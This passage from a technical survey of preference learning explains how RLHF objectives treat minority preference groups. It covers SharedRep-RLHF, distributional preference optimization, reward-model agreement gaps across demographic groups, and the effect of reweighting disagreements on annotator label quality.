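The loss to a majority can be large. Suppose 90% of people want answer A, 10% want answer B, and each gets a reward of 1 for the answer they want and 0 for the other. Ignoring the KL penalty, the objective makes the model give each answer half the time. Compared with always answering A, this raises the minority's satisfaction from 0% to 50% but lowers the majority's from 100% to 50%, so 50% of all users are satisfied instead of 90%. The result is much better when one answer can please both groups, because the objective then favours that answer.

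Although the objective doesn't include each group's share, a group with a small share can still score poorly. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated one of the original experiments, in which a majority wants positive film reviews and a minority wants concise ones. They varied the minority's share from 1% to 20%. The minority's score fell as its share shrank, and came close to the majority's only at about 20%. A reward model trained on very few comparisons is inaccurate, so the language model optimises a poor estimate of what the minority wants. Longer training on those comparisons wouldn't supply the missing information.

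They propose learning the features of good answers from everyone's comparisons, and using each group's own comparisons only to learn how to combine those features. In their analysis, the bound on the reward model's error shrinks with the square root of the size of the whole dataset instead of the group's share. For a minority with 500 of 10,000 comparisons, this part of the bound becomes about 4.5 times smaller. On sentiment, mathematics and dialogue tasks, the method improved win rates over MaxMin-RLHF by up to 20%. The objective stayed the same, and the gain came from using the data better, which depends on the groups having something in common.

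Another successor, *MPO* (2025), mixes policies already trained on separate preferences, which avoids some of the practical difficulties of training directly for the worst-off group.

### Learning how opinions are distributed

A developer may want the model to reproduce the range of opinions in a population instead of favouring any group. Yao and colleagues designed Group Distributional Preference Optimization for this. The model first picks a belief $b$, such as "somewhat good job", and then writes a response that expresses it:

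$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_b p_\theta(b \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid b, x)$$

The loss has two parts. A calibration term pulls the probability of each belief towards its share in the survey. A DPO term compares responses *given* the belief, so a supporter's comparison no longer cancels an opponent's. *A-IPO* (2025) points out that the method reduces to ordinary DPO if there is only one category of belief.

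Yao and colleagues tested the method on the same survey opinions as DPO and on Amazon film reviews, treating the star rating as the belief. More training moved the model away from the target distribution under DPO but towards it under the new method. This is strong evidence that the problem was the objective rather than the length of training.

The majority's opinion appears less often than under DPO, but only down to its real share. The method also needs a belief label for each response and a target distribution for each question. Surveys supply these for some political topics, but few developers would have them for everyday requests.

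### Group labels and bad labels

Most of these methods require data on who belongs to which group. Just Train Twice needs that information only for a small validation set, which it uses to choose the first model's stopping time and the number of repeats. MaxMin-RLHF can infer groups if the data identify which comparisons came from the same annotator.

The choice of labels also determines which gaps a developer can see. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, measured how often nine reward models agreed with people in PRISM. For one Llama-based model, agreement differed by at most 0.8 points between genders but by up to 10 points between religions. A developer who had recorded only gender would have found almost nothing to correct. (A larger number of groups makes a wide gap more likely by chance, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.)

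Giving extra weight to badly fitted examples also gives more weight to mistakes and to labels from careless or hostile annotators. If one group labels at random, the model's loss on that group's new comparisons can't fall below about 0.69. If the loss for another group is 0.3 and the settings are the same as before, the random labels would have about 98% of the weight after 1,000 steps. Including the group's name in the prompt would limit the damage to other users, but most of the training would be wasted.

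*Multi-Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* shows the trade-off with real annotators from seven countries. The researchers identified comparisons on which a general reward model disagreed with a country's annotators, then trained reward models for each country with different weights on those comparisons. The figures are average accuracies.

| Training data | All of the country's comparisons | Those where the general model disagreed |
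|---|---|---|
| Everything, weighted equally | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Only the disagreements | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| More weight on disagreements | 56.6% | 46.7% |
| Less weight on disagreements | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Only the disagreements, with less weight on the most extreme | 62.7% | 40.6% |

Concentrating on disagreements made the models worse overall. Some of the most extreme disagreements were plainly bad labels, such as a preference for an answer about cheesecake that ended in stray computer code. But giving all disagreements less weight made the models worse at predicting what was distinctive about each country. The method in the last row scored best overall, though only 0.6 points ahead of equal weighting. It also kept more of the disagreements than equal weighting did.

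When an annotator disagrees with a general model, the disagreement alone doesn't show whether the label is a mistake or a sincere preference. Asking several people from the same group to label the same comparison would help, because they would rarely make the same careless error, so a repeated answer more likely reflects a shared preference. This would cost more and wouldn't catch annotators who had agreed to give the same dishonest answer.
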